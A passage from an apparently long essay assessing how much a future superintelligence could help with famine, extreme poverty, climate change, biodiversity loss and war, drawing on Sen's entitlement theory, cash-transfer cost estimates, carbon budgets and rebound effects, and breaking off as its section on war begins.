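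Suppose 100 families of farm labourers and 100 city families share a weekly supply of 2,000 kilos of rice. Each family spends 10 rupees on rice, so the price settles at 1 rupee a kilo and each family gets 10 kilos. Then a boom in the city lets each family there spend 30 rupees. Total spending doubles to 4,000 rupees, so the price doubles to 2 rupees a kilo, and a labourer's family can buy only 5 kilos with its 10 rupees. If a family needs 7 kilos to survive, the labourers starve even though the supply of rice hasn't changed.

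Sen thought something like this happened in the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed perhaps two to three million people. Sen (1985) later called it a "boom famine" in the lecture *Food, Economics and Entitlements*. War spending raised incomes in Calcutta and pushed up prices, but much of the rural labouring class did not share in the expansion. Fishermen also suffered, because fish fell in price relative to the grain they needed to buy. In "slump famines", such as the one in the Ethiopian province of Wollo in 1973, incomes collapse and food prices may hardly rise. Traders moved food out of Wollo, as they had out of Ireland in the 1840s, because people elsewhere could pay more.

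The facts about Bengal are in dispute. In *How Sen's Theory Can Cause Famines*, Bowbrick accuses Sen of misrepresenting his sources more than 30 times, and argues that no group could have eaten enough extra food to leave millions starving. The objection has some force against the rice example, in which city families eat 50% more than before. If Bowbrick is right, Bengal had a real shortage, and a government that followed Sen might fail to import food when it had to. But the entitlement approach doesn't require food to be plentiful, because even in a shortage, people's lack of money or land determines who goes hungry. Sen accepted that food supply per head fell in the Sahel famines of the early 1970s, and he held that there can be reason to import food even in a famine without a shortage.

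Sen thought it hopeless to look for one indicator that always gives early warning of famine. Somebody has to work out how wages, prices and jobs are changing for each vulnerable group, and an AI that followed every local market could do this far better than an overworked ministry. It could also advise on whether to give cash or food as relief. Sen argued that cash sometimes works better, because traders will bring food to people who can pay, and families can stay at home instead of moving to camps. Food can be better when traders manipulate the market or people are too near death to wait. But Sen also thought that prevention depends on how quickly newspapers and opposition parties make hunger a political issue, which puts pressure on governments more than it informs them.

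He acknowledged that the approach fits famine better than the long-lasting hunger that affects most of the 645 million. For instance, the approach does little to explain how a family divides its food or why a farmer eats less this year to invest in next year's crop.

Sen's explanation of why rich countries have no famines is the most relevant to superintelligence. Their high average incomes would not feed someone without a job. He thought that the unemployment in Britain and America when he wrote would have caused widespread starvation without social security. People without valuable labour or other property eat because a government entitles them to an income.

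### What it would cost to give poor people the money

If poor people lack purchasing power, governments could give them money. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2026) estimates that direct transfers could cut the global rate of extreme poverty to 1 percent, or about 80 million people, for $304 billion a year, which is 0.28 percent of world GDP. The target is 1 percent rather than zero because reaching the last poor households would require paying nearly everybody.

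The researchers used household surveys from 34 countries, which together have 76 percent of the world's extremely poor people. A survey covers only a tiny fraction of a country's households, so officials don't know what most households consume, and asking would tempt people to understate it. Governments therefore look at things they can check, such as what a house is built of. The researchers trained a statistical model to use this kind of information to predict consumption and choose how much each household should receive. They set it to minimise the poverty gap, the total amount by which people fall short of the poverty line. Minimising the number of poor people instead could direct money to those just below the line, who are the cheapest to lift over it, and leave out the poorest.

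Bringing the poverty rate down to 1 percent in each of the 34 countries would cost $211 billion a year. With perfect information about every household, the same reduction in the poverty gap would cost $52 billion. The difference arises because officials cannot always tell which households are poor. Two households might have the same walls, roof and number of children, while one lives on $1.15 a person a day and the other on $2.65. If the poverty line is $2.15, an official who knew this would give $1.00 a person to the first household only. An official who could not tell them apart would have to give $1.00 a person to both, and so would spend twice as much.

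Three-quarters of the $211 billion is the cost of not knowing who is poor, which complicates the claim that people already know how to end poverty and merely lack the will. AI is well suited to reducing that cost, but the gains so far are modest. In Togo, adding satellite images to the survey data cut the cost by 6 percent, while using images alone raised it by 18 percent. A superintelligence might do much better with phone and bank records, but this would require close surveillance of poor people, who might reasonably object.

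Still, there is strong evidence that the world lacks the will to fund the transfers. It spends about eight times their $304 billion cost on alcohol. Members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, gave foreign aid worth 0.21 percent of world GDP in 2023 and have since cut it sharply. The charity Action Against Hunger told Nutrition Insight that cuts had forced it to reduce its staff by more than 60 percent. Yet in a poll of 14,150 people in 18 countries, which Sahoo and colleagues cite, 73.5 percent of those in OECD countries supported giving 0.5 percent of GDP to governments in poor countries. This suggests that voters would not reject the idea outright, but it may show little about how they would vote if their taxes rose, since supporting aid in a survey costs nothing.

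The headline figure also uses the older poverty line of $2.15 a day. Moving to the $3.00 line raises the cost for the 34 countries by 64 percent, and if the same ratio held worldwide, the total would be about $500 billion. The transfers would average 16 percent of GDP across the 34 countries, far more than most of their governments could raise themselves. The figure leaves out wider economic effects. Foreign money on that scale could push up the exchange rate and hurt exporters, but when researchers gave large transfers to villages in rural Kenya, the local economy grew by $2.50 for every dollar given.

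The $304 billion is an annual cost, because many people would become poor again if the payments stopped. Some would use the money to start a business or buy livestock and would need less later, but the estimate doesn't account for this.

### Seeds, forecasts and tutors

Cash increases what people can spend, while new technology can increase what they produce or lower the price of what they buy. The best evidence that technology does this on a large scale comes from the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding crop varieties from the 1960s onwards. The effect is hard to measure by comparing countries that adopted the seeds with countries that didn't, because well-run countries may have adopted them faster, and their economies would have grown anyway.

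*Two Blades of Grass* (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, 2021) separates the effect of new crop varieties from that of good government by using the order in which the varieties arrived. Breeders produced better wheat and rice in the 1960s but took much longer over crops such as cassava. A country's early gains therefore depended heavily on which crops suited its soil and climate, and not only on how well its government performed. The paper found that the new varieties raised yields by 44 percent between 1965 and 2010, with further gains as farmers shifted land and labour. A ten-year delay would have left income per head in the developing world 17 percent lower in 2010. It would also have added 223 million people to the developing world's population, because higher yields slowed population growth.

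This is good evidence against the view that research achieves little until institutions improve. It also suggests that the gain might be very large if a superintelligence could bring forward a comparable advance for African crops by ten years. But the Green Revolution took decades, and farmers didn't always adopt seeds that would have been profitable. *Technology and Economic Development*, a survey of the evidence by Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson (2026), cites research showing that farmers held back because they didn't know how to use the new seeds, and learned from experience and from their neighbours. In western Kenya, farmers passed up fertiliser that looked profitable, then bought it when researchers briefly offered free delivery just after the harvest, when they had money. An AI adviser could help a good deal with the lack of knowledge, but the Kenyan farmers needed a well-timed offer.

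AI already gives some farmers useful information. Indian farmers have to decide when to sow before they know when the monsoon will settle in, and a dry spell after the first rains can kill the seedlings. In 2025, India's agriculture ministry texted AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to about 38 million farmers in 13 states, up to four weeks ahead. The rains began early that year and then stalled, as the forecasts had predicted. In telephone surveys in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar, 31 to 52 percent of farmers said they had changed their planting decisions.

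Those surveys had no comparison group and did not measure harvests or incomes. Better evidence comes from an earlier randomised trial of an older kind of forecast in 250 villages in Telangana, which Fiona Burlig and colleagues describe in *Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation* (2024). Farmers who learned that the rains would come later than they had expected planted about a fifth less land, while those who got good news spent more on seed and other inputs. A reliable forecast can change what poor farmers do at very little cost per person. Farmers without land get no direct benefit, although more farm work or cheaper food might help them.

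Results from education are also encouraging. In *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone*, Google DeepMind (2026) reports a randomised trial in which teachers led pupils in using the company's Gemini tutor for eight weeks. Maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, which is more than a year of typical progress and would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. Stronger students gained most. Google was testing its own product, and the trial was too short to show whether the gains last, but they are far bigger than any Sarewitz and Nelson had found for classroom computers in 2008. Many of the poorest children could not use the tutor. Nearly a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa lack reliable electricity and more than two-thirds lack dependable internet, according to Premier Media's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an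 Era of Weak Growth*.

### How advanced AI could make poor countries poorer

Nearly all poor households can earn an income only from their labour, with whatever skills and health go with it. The World Bank concludes that jobs are the main way out of poverty. This dependence on labour also means that a machine that does the same work more cheaply can take away most of a poor household's entitlement in Sen's sense, even if the world as a whole gets richer.

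Korinek and Stiglitz explain that an invention lets an economy produce more from the same inputs, so in principle everybody could gain, but the market doesn't ensure that they do. Wages rise if the invention makes firms want more workers at the old wage, and fall if it makes them want fewer. When wages fall, the owners of capital can receive the whole gain and part of what workers used to earn.

Countries that export minerals or oil face a similar danger. Korinek and Stiglitz describe a world in which rich countries combine skilled labour, L, with natural resources, N, that they buy from a poorer country:

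Y = L^γ × N^(1−γ)

In competitive markets, the resource exporter receives a share 1 − γ of world output, Y. Suppose output is 100 and that share is 20 percent, so the exporter gets 20. If AI raises output to 120 but lets factories use resources so sparingly that the share drops to 10 percent, the exporter gets 12, which is 40 percent less than before.

Within a country, a government could tax the winners and compensate the losers. Korinek and Stiglitz think these taxes might do little economic harm, because much of the gain would go to people who had done nothing to earn it. But no government can tax winners in California to compensate losers in Malawi.

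The argument doesn't prove that workers must lose. Korinek and Stiglitz note that if a technology is an unambiguous improvement and the long-run interest rate stays the same, workers eventually gain, because investors build more capital for them to work with. They also show that some innovations can reduce the demand for labour even after the stock of capital has adjusted. Superintelligence combined with cheap robots would severely test the optimistic result, since it could replace workers in nearly every job at once. If a machine could do a day's farm work for $1, employers would have little reason to pay a person more than that, which is too little for a family to live on.

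Pritchett thinks this kind of harm has already begun, and blames border controls. *Why Are Geniuses Destroying Jobs in Uganda?* (Center for Global Development, 2017) describes a Ugandan airport that had replaced its parking attendants with an automatic payment system, though the country badly needed jobs for its young people. In 2007, a long-distance lorry driver earned $19.67 an hour in the United States and less than $2 in the twenty countries with the lowest wages, after adjusting for prices. Pritchett reckons that about $4 an hour would attract plenty of foreign drivers if they were allowed in. Because they aren't, he argues, American firms see drivers as scarce and hire talented engineers to design machines that replace them. The machines then spread to countries where workers are abundant.

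That is a persuasive account of why firms in rich countries invent labour-saving machines. It is less clear why a Ugandan airport, which could hire attendants at low wages, would buy one. Perhaps the system was very cheap once somebody had designed it, or perhaps it stopped fees from going missing. The first possibility is worrying because AI software costs little to copy, so low wages would protect workers less from being replaced.

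*The Next Great Divergence*, a December 2025 UN Development Programme report focused on Asia and the Pacific, warned that AI could reverse the long narrowing of the gap between countries, because those with electricity, skills and computing power will benefit first. It also estimated that AI could add about two percentage points to the region's annual growth. The risk it describes is therefore mainly one of unequal gains, since a country can fall behind others without its people becoming poorer.

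### The case for faster catch-up

Poor countries have one advantage, which is that they can copy. A country at the frontier has to invent its next technology, while a country behind it can adopt what already exists. Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps put this into a simple model in 1966, and Acemoglu and colleagues build on the same idea:

growth of the poorer country's technology = φ × (T − A)/A

T is the level of technology at the frontier, A is the level in the poorer country, and φ measures how well that country absorbs new methods. The further behind the country is, the faster it can grow. Eventually it grows at the same rate as the frontier, g, but remains behind, with T/A constant at 1 + g/φ.

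If the frontier grows by 2 percent a year and φ is 1 percent, the frontier ends up three times as advanced as the poorer country. If AI raises growth at the frontier to 10 percent and φ stays the same, the poorer country eventually grows by 10 percent too, but the frontier ends up eleven times as advanced. If AI also raises φ to 5 percent, the ratio returns to three. So poor countries can grow faster even as the gap between countries widens, and a family trying to get above a fixed poverty line should care much more about the growth than about the gap.

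Acemoglu and his colleagues attribute a low φ to weak schools, poor management, lack of credit, bad institutions, and technologies that don't suit local conditions. AI could help with several of these by teaching, advising small firms, and adapting machines or crops to places that no foreign company has studied. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) calls AI a rare path to greater prosperity for developing economies, but notes that earlier technological revolutions left much of the developing world behind.

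Amodei's dream scenario of 20 percent annual growth would be faster than anything in East Asia's history, but even past rates would greatly reduce poverty. The World Bank projects that the extreme poverty rate would fall to 1.2 percent by 2050 if every country reduced poverty as fast as South Korea once did. But the projection leaves out what Korinek and Stiglitz fear most. South Korea grew by employing its workers in factories that sold to the world, and advanced AI may prevent other countries from doing the same by making factory workers unnecessary. A country could adopt the newest technology and grow very fast while most of its people remained out of work.

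### What would have to be true

Dividing the world's present consumption equally would give everyone about $22 a day, roughly Pritchett and Viarengo's high poverty line, or slightly below it after inflation. Ending poverty by that standard would therefore take much more production as well as a fairer division, and a superintelligence that greatly increased output would supply something the world lacks. But the world already produces many times what it would take to end extreme poverty.

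For work to lift people over the low poverty line, AI would have to raise poor people's earnings faster than it replaces their labor. The World Bank estimates that raising poor workers' earnings to match those of comparable workers who aren't poor could cut extreme poverty by nearly half. That would still leave hundreds of millions of people who need more than better-paid work, including those too old or ill to work.

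If labour loses most of its value, poor people would need another source of income, such as transfers or a share in the capital that replaced them. This should become easier to pay for, since $304 billion would be only about 0.03 percent of GDP in a world economy ten times as large. But people in rich countries would have to keep paying every year for people in other countries, even after they no longer needed those people's work. Rich countries have not been willing to pay 0.28 percent, and they would not necessarily become more generous as the cost fell, though some probably would.

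The money would also have to reach the people who need it. *Extreme Poverty* (Mahler, 2026) reports that over half of the world's poor live in countries where poverty is increasing, often because of conflict and weak governance. A superintelligence could identify every poor household in such a country and work out exactly what each needs, but it would still need the cooperation of whoever controls the roads, the banks and the phone network to pay them.

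## Climate change and ecosystem loss: time limits and irreversible damage

A remedy for poverty that came ten years late would fail everyone who died in the meantime, but it would work as well for the living as it would have earlier. Ten more years of emissions, however, would worsen climate change, and waiting can make some ecosystem loss irreversible, because a species' genes are lost when it dies out. How much a superintelligence could help with these two problems therefore depends heavily on when it arrives, as well as on what it can do.

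### What remains of the carbon budget

Warming from carbon dioxide depends almost entirely on the total amount people have emitted, regardless of when they emitted it. The best estimate is about 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes. If emissions stopped, the warming would roughly stop, but it would not reverse. To lower the temperature, people would have to take carbon dioxide out of the air.

The same relation lets scientists convert a temperature limit into a carbon budget, which is the amount people can still emit before warming reaches the limit. Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, calculated the budget for 1.5°C as it stood at the start of 2026:

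1. Human activity had warmed the planet by an average of 1.24°C over the decade from 2016 to 2025.
2. Methane and other influences will probably add 0.10°C, which leaves 0.16°C for carbon dioxide.
3. At 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, 0.16°C allows about 360 billion tonnes, counted from the middle of that decade.
4. People emitted 213 billion tonnes between then and the end of 2025, and thawing permafrost and similar feedbacks use up about 7 billion more.

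These rounded inputs leave about 140 billion tonnes, compared with the published figure of 130 billion. *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026*, released by the Global Carbon Project in November 2026, gives a newer estimate of 150 billion. It also projects emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes this year. At that rate, the budget would last about three and a half years (150 ÷ 43.3).

The later estimate is larger because scientists keep revising the inputs, and small revisions matter when so little is left. According to Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026), the budget was 130 billion tonnes, the same as a year earlier, although people had emitted 42 billion tonnes in between. It had not shrunk because human-caused warming had risen less than expected. Forster and colleagues note that the budget could be about 200 billion tonnes higher or lower depending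 on how far countries cut methane and other pollutants, an uncertainty larger than the budget itself. Keeping emissions within 130 billion tonnes also gives only an even chance of staying below 1.5°C. For an 83 percent chance, the budget was 30 billion tonnes, less than this year's emissions.

Higher limits leave more room. A year ago the Global Carbon Project put the budgets at 525 billion tonnes for 1.7°C and 1,055 billion for 2°C, and subtracting this year's emissions leaves about 480 and 1,010 billion. These budgets show what waiting costs. If emissions fall in a straight line to zero, they add up to half of what they would have been at a constant rate. With a budget B, annual emissions E and a delay of d years before the fall begins, the time available to reach zero is

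T = 2 × (B/E − d)

Each year of delay therefore takes two years off the time for the transition. The table counts from January 2027.

| Warming limit | Budget (billion tonnes) | Years to reach zero, starting in 2027 | Years to reach zero, starting in 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 150 | 7 | Budget already spent |
| 1.7°C | 480 | 22 | 6 |
| 2°C | 1,010 | 47 | 31 |

### Would fusion come too late?

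Friedman imagines a superintelligence arriving in 2035 and argues that by then even nuclear fusion could not solve climate change. He writes that once people have used up the carbon budget, the world passes tipping points and the changes sustain themselves. His examples are the collapse of the West Antarctic Ice Sheet and the death of the Amazon rainforest.

Friedman is very probably right about the 1.5°C limit. If emissions stay near today's level until 2035, no invention made then could stop the world from passing it. But a carbon budget is the amount of carbon dioxide that gives a chosen chance of staying under a limit that governments picked, and using it up does not trigger a physical tipping point. The risk to the ice sheet and the forest rises as the planet warms, and scientists cannot say exactly how much warming would start the collapse of either. If using up the 1.5°C budget made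 the problem unsolvable, Friedman's own remedies would fail too, since a carbon tax and a rebuilt grid would not end the world's emissions in three and a half years.

Suppose emissions stay at 43.3 billion tonnes a year until 2035, and a superintelligence then produces a cheap fusion reactor that helps bring them to zero over twenty years. People would emit about 346 billion tonnes while waiting and 433 billion during the decline. Together, these emissions would exceed the 1.5°C budget by 629 billion tonnes, enough to add another 0.28°C, so warming would peak at about 1.8°C. That is considerably worse than if we acted now, but much better than the 3°C or more that Friedman's machine predicts, so a late solution would still be worth a great deal.

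Twenty years might be optimistic, because the world would have to build so many reactors. The International Energy Agency's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) puts world electricity use in 2025 at 28,600 terawatt-hours (TWh). Fossil fuels supply a bit more than half of that, roughly 16,000 TWh. A one-gigawatt reactor running 90 percent of the time makes about 8 TWh a year, so replacing the fossil share would take 2,000 reactors, or two a week for twenty years. Running the world's cars, boilers and steelworks on electricity would take many more. Owners of existing coal plants would also keep them open unless governments closed them or a new reactor cost less to build and run than their plants cost to run.

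Friedman's argument is stronger on damage that nobody could reverse. Getting from 1.8°C back to 1.5°C would mean removing around 630 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Forster and colleagues explain that such calculations assume removing a tonne cools the planet as much as emitting one warms it. That is probably accurate for a small overshoot, but some models suggest it is less accurate for a large one. Even a full return to 1.5°C would not refreeze an ice sheet on any timescale that matters to people now alive. Sea level has risen by 23 centimetres since 1901, and in recent years by almost 4 millimetres a year.

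### Inventing it and building it

Carbon removal is one of the areas where a great inventor could help most, because it has barely begun. Planting and regrowing forests removes about 2.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, according to a thread by Friedlingstein (2026), who leads the Global Carbon Project's budget. All the newer methods, such as machines that filter carbon dioxide from the air, removed 0.002 billion tonnes in 2025, less than half an hour of the world's fossil emissions. Removing 630 billion tonnes over fifty years would require more than 6,000 times what the newer methods removed in 2025, every year.

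Physics permits removing carbon dioxide from the air, but separating out a tonne takes at least about 120 kilowatt-hours of energy, however efficient the machine. At that minimum, removing 12.6 billion tonnes a year would take about 1,500 TWh, or 5 percent of the electricity the world used in 2025. Today's machines need more than ten times the minimum, much of it as heat. A superintelligence could plausibly close much of that gap, but even a perfect machine would need a large new energy supply and somewhere to put the carbon dioxide. Someone would also have to pay for the removal, because the operator cannot sell clean air.

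Materials research is similarly divided between prediction and laboratory work. Google DeepMind's GNoME system predicted more than two million crystal structures, some of which might make better batteries or solar cells. Chemists still have to make each promising one, test whether it lasts, and work out how to manufacture it. A more capable system would choose better candidates, so chemists would waste less laboratory time.

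Much of the delay in clean energy comes after the technology has been invented, though. Solar power, wind power and electric vehicles already offset about two-thirds of the emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise cause, according to Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026). Deng, Zhu and colleagues calculate in *Global carbon emissions and decarbonization in 2025* (2026) that clean electricity avoided 10.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, but fossil emissions still rose by 0.7 percent. Fossil emissions will probably fall by 0.4 percent in 2026, but Carbon Brief attributes most of the fall to the conflict with Iran, which closed the Strait of Hormuz and cut oil use. Peat fires and damage to forests in Southeast Asia have still pushed total emissions to a record.

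The technology companies have run into the same delays. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reported in April 2026 that five of them now spend more on capital projects than the whole world invests in producing oil and gas. They have the best AI and a strong motive to get electricity quickly, but they still face waits for grid connections, opposition from local residents, and shortages of turbines and chips. Some developers in the United States have responded by planning their own gas-fired power stations. A superintelligence might speed up the engineering studies and paperwork for a grid connection, but it could not decide whether a village must accept a power line.

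### The emissions AI could cut by 2035

The best-known estimate of what AI might contribute comes from *Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025), by a team led by the economist Nicholas Stern. It concluded that AI could reduce annual emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes by 2035. The estimate counts all greenhouse gases by their warming effect and covers three sectors that produce nearly half of the world's emissions.

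| Sector | How AI would help | Annual saving (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Better forecasts and grid management let solar and wind deliver up to 20% more from the same equipment | 1.8 |
| Meat and dairy | Better taste and texture, and perhaps lower cost, make people switch to alternative proteins | 0.9 to 3.0 |
| Cars and other light vehicles | More shared journeys, cheaper batteries and better-placed chargers | 0.5 to 0.6 |

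For the proteins and vehicles, the researchers based their method on how new products have spread in the past, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as the market fills. They rated each low-carbon product's affordability, attractiveness and accessibility on a five-step scale and matched each of the 125 possible combinations of ratings to a market share. They then judged what the ratings would be in 2035 with and without AI, and converted the difference in market share into emissions. For power, they thought solar and wind were already so cheap that AI would hardly affect how many people buy them, so the whole saving comes from using the equipment better.

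The estimated effect of AI therefore depends mostly on a judgment about how much AI will improve each product, which the model converts into tonnes but does not test. More than half of the 5.4 billion tonnes comes from the most ambitious assumption about food, in which alternative proteins cost no more than meat and dairy in every category and take 27 to 50 percent of the market. The researchers expect a share of 8 to 14 percent without AI. The baseline also assumes that governments keep the climate pledges they have announced. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out industry, heating and aviation, along with any help AI might give to investors and policymakers, and it covers only the kind of AI that existed at the time of writing. It is a reasonable sketch of what ordinary AI could do if people used it well, but it is of little use for judging what superintelligence could do.

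### Why data-centre electricity is a different kind of number

Data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, about 1.7 percent of the world's total. In April, the IEA projected that they would use 950 TWh in 2030 and that their emissions would be around 0.35 billion tonnes in 2035. Stern and colleagues estimate 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes for 2035. Compared with savings of at least 3.2 billion tonnes, the IEA's figure seems to mean that AI will prevent about nine times as many emissions as it causes.

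That conclusion doesn't follow, because the IEA projected what it expects to happen, while Stern and colleagues estimated what could happen if companies and consumers adopted particular uses of AI. The data centres will use electricity whether or not people eat the new proteins. The IEA's figure also covers all data centres, including those that store photographs and stream films. Most of what they run has nothing to do with the climate, and some of it helps oil companies find oil, so building twice as many would not double the savings. Emissions also depend on the local grid. Generating 950 TWh would cause 0.38 billion tonnes of emissions on a grid that emits 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, but very little with nuclear or solar power.

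By the same figures, data centres accounted for roughly 8 percent of the growth in the world's electricity demand in 2025, compared with the 20 percent of recent growth that Friedman's machine attributes to them. Their consumption grew by 17 percent, or about 70 TWh, while the world's grew by 3 percent, or about 830 TWh. The share is much higher in some places, and the IEA says growth could be faster after 2030, but data centres are still a modest part of the climate problem worldwide.

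### Rebound

Neither comparison includes the rebound effect, in which greater efficiency makes something cheaper to use and people respond by using more of it. Suppose engineers halve the fuel a car needs per kilometre. If people drive the same distance, they use half as much fuel. But driving now costs less, so they may drive further. When a 1 percent fall in the cost of driving leads people to drive about e percent more, fuel use changes by a factor of

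2^(e − 1)

If e is 0.3, fuel use falls by 38 percent instead of 50. If e is 1, the extra driving cancels the whole saving. If e is 1.5, people burn 41 percent more fuel than before the improvement, which economists call backfire.

AI is an example of efficiency and total use rising together. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently dropped at least tenfold each year, while the electricity used by AI-focused data centres rose by 50 percent in 2025. Electricity use rose partly because tasks became cheaper, but also because models can now do new things, such as making videos and carrying out long tasks on their own, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short written answer.

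Rebound could undo some of the emissions savings that Stern and colleagues project. They expect AI to cut emissions by 0.4 billion tonnes a year by getting people to share vehicles, but cheap driverless taxis might lead people to stop taking the bus or to live further from work. The researchers say they left such effects out, and add that some could be helpful, for example if energy saved in factories went to carbon removal. Most other research has the same gap. Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill (2026), in *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being*, reviewed 523 studies of AI and the environment and found that only 11 percent looked at wider effects such as rebound. Of the studies of particular applications, 92 percent reached positive conclusions about AI, compared with 53 percent of those that considered wider effects. Researchers often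 study applications designed to help the environment, which may explain much of that difference.

### Whether growth would swamp the gains

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) apply the idea of rebound to the whole economy. They belong to the post-growth school, which holds that rich countries should stop pursuing GDP growth and aim directly for well-being within environmental limits. They argue that economic activity is closely tied to energy and material use. If advanced AI made the economy grow explosively, the added production would far outweigh any efficiency gains, and the result could be catastrophic for the environment. They add that an AI built in an economy that aims for endless growth would learn to pursue growth too.

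Environmental damage equals output multiplied by the damage done per unit of output. At 20 percent annual growth, the rate in Amodei's dream scenario for poor countries, output would grow to 6.2 times its starting level in ten years. To keep damage constant, damage per unit would have to fall by 84 percent over that period, or about 17 percent a year. Over the past decade, the world economy grew by roughly 3 percent a year and carbon dioxide emissions by 0.3 percent, so emissions per unit of output fell by less than 3 percent a year.

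The usual reply is that growth can be decoupled from damage. Friedlingstein counts 59 economies that emitted less fossil carbon dioxide in 2025 than in 2019 even though their output had grown. Global emissions are also rising much more slowly than in the decade before, when they grew by 1.7 percent a year. The IEA estimates that economic growth caused by AI would raise energy demand in 2035 by only 1 to 4 percent, because most of that growth would be in services that use little energy. It thinks energy policy and technology matter far more. The agency also believes that well-documented uses of AI could save about 3 percent of the world's energy by 2035, if companies overcome the obstacles to adopting them.

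This is a good reply for carbon dioxide, because a kilowatt-hour from a solar panel does the same work as one from coal. It is weaker for land and materials, which often have no equally clean replacement, and Friedlingstein's count covers only fossil carbon dioxide. The IEA's estimate also doesn't directly answer O'Neill and colleagues, because the agency modelled a moderate boost to productivity and they are worried about an explosive one. Their claim that AI will absorb the aims of the economy around it is more speculative, since a company that wants growth can still train a model to do what each user asks.

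One of their proposals, a cap on resource use, does not depend on giving up growth. The cap would stop rebound from raising total use. If a government limits the total fuel drivers can burn, more efficient cars let people travel further on the same fuel, and extra demand raises the price of fuel instead of emissions. Many economists who reject the post-growth position support a cap on carbon for this reason.

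### What is destroying ecosystems

The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) assesses research on nature for governments, much as the better-known climate panel does for the climate. In its 2019 global assessment, IPBES estimated that about a million species face extinction, and named five direct causes of ecosystem loss, in order of their worldwide effect:

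1. changes in how people use land and sea, above all the spread of farming
2. direct exploitation, such as fishing, hunting and logging
3. climate change
4. pollution
5. invasive species

Better knowledge would probably help most with pollution and invasive species. Farmers apply much more fertiliser than their crops absorb, and the rest runs into rivers and coastal waters. A system that calculated how much fertiliser each part of a field needed could reduce both farmers' costs and the pollution. Early detection often determines whether an invasive species can be removed, because removing a few animals from an island is far easier than removing an established population.

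Better information could prevent some overfishing, but not all of it. In the 1980s, Canadian government scientists overestimated the number of cod off Newfoundland, and the government allowed boats to catch too many. The stock collapsed, the government closed the fishery in 1992, and cod have never returned to their former numbers. A better estimate could have prevented some of this loss. In many other fisheries, governments know the safe catch but permit more, or cannot enforce their limits.

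Land use is the most important cause and the hardest to judge. Higher yields could let farmers grow the same food on fewer fields, and if alternative proteins took half the market for meat and dairy, they would free an enormous area of pasture. But rebound applies to land as well, because a crop variety that makes farming more profitable at the edge of a forest gives people a reason to clear more of it. Brazil's experience in the Amazon suggests that information can help reduce deforestation when a government acts on it. In 2004 officials began using satellite alerts to send inspectors to places where people were felling trees. They also took other measures, and by 2012 annual deforestation had fallen by about 80 percent. It rose again later, when the government weakened enforcement, even though the satellites had improved.

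### Restoring, reviving and replacing

How much of this damage a superintelligence could repair depends partly on what people count as the loss. The Global Carbon Project finds that new and regrown forests take up about half as much carbon dioxide as permanent deforestation releases. But in this measure, a tonne of carbon in a eucalyptus plantation counts the same as a tonne in an ancient rainforest, even though the plantation may hold very few of the rainforest's species. If countries planted enough eucalyptus, they could offset all the carbon dioxide from deforestation while species continued to disappear.

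Restoring an ecosystem can count as solving its loss if the original species have survived somewhere. Przewalski's horse died out in the wild in the 1960s and survived only in captivity. Breeders began returning the horses to Mongolia in the 1990s, and wild herds live there again. A superintelligence that could plan such projects and predict which soils, insects and plants each species needs might restore many places that people now regard as lost. Governments would then have to keep the land from being cleared again.

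Reviving a species after its last member has died is much harder. In 2003 scientists cloned the bucardo, a Spanish wild goat that had died out three years earlier, but the kid lived for only a few minutes. In 2025 Colossal Biosciences made 20 edits to the DNA of grey wolves and announced that it had brought back the dire wolf, which disappeared more than 10,000 years ago. The two species differ at millions of points in their DNA, so the pups are better described as grey wolves with some traits of dire wolves. A superintelligence might be able to make every edit, and an animal with a complete dire wolf genome could much more reasonably be called a dire wolf. It would still grow up without a pack to learn from, in a landscape without most of the prey its ancestors hunted. A lasting recovery would require a varied population that could live and breed without help.

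Engineered substitutes replace what an ecosystem did for people. In parts of Sichuan, farmers who lack enough wild insects pollinate their pear trees by hand, and small robots might one day do it more cheaply. Either method solves a shortage of pears, but neither reduces the loss of the bees. What economists call "weak sustainability" allows people to run down nature as long as they build up something of equal value, while "strong sustainability" holds that some parts of nature have no acceptable substitute.

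Whichever side of that dispute is right, substitution has a practical difficulty, because people would have to know what they were replacing. IPBES estimates that there are around eight million animal and plant species, but scientists have named only about two million species of any kind. A superintelligence could not rebuild a beetle species that went extinct before anyone collected it, because the information would no longer exist anywhere. It could do more for a species whose tissue had been frozen, and people can collect samples from known threatened species without any new invention.

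## War: which causes of conflict better advice could remove

Unlike carbon dioxide, an enemy reacts to plans made against it, and it may have its own superintelligence to advise it. The extent to which better advice could reduce war depends on why people fight when they could make a deal instead.

War has become more common. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (*UCDP*, 2026) counted 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most since its records began in 1946. It classifies 13 of them as wars, meaning they caused at least 1,000 battle deaths in the year. Eight of the 65 conflicts were between states, up from two in 2023. The other 57 were between a government and an armed group.

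Organised violence killed about 244,600 people in 2025. Semafor's *Conflicts at highest level since WWII* (2026) gives 187,000 for 2024. About 153,000 of the 2025 deaths came from fighting that involved a state, including 94,700 in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Another 76,500 died in deliberate attacks on civilians, above all in Sudan, where a paramilitary force carried out massacres after capturing the city of El Fasher. Fighting between groups such as drug cartels killed the remaining 14,500.

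### A deal that beats fighting

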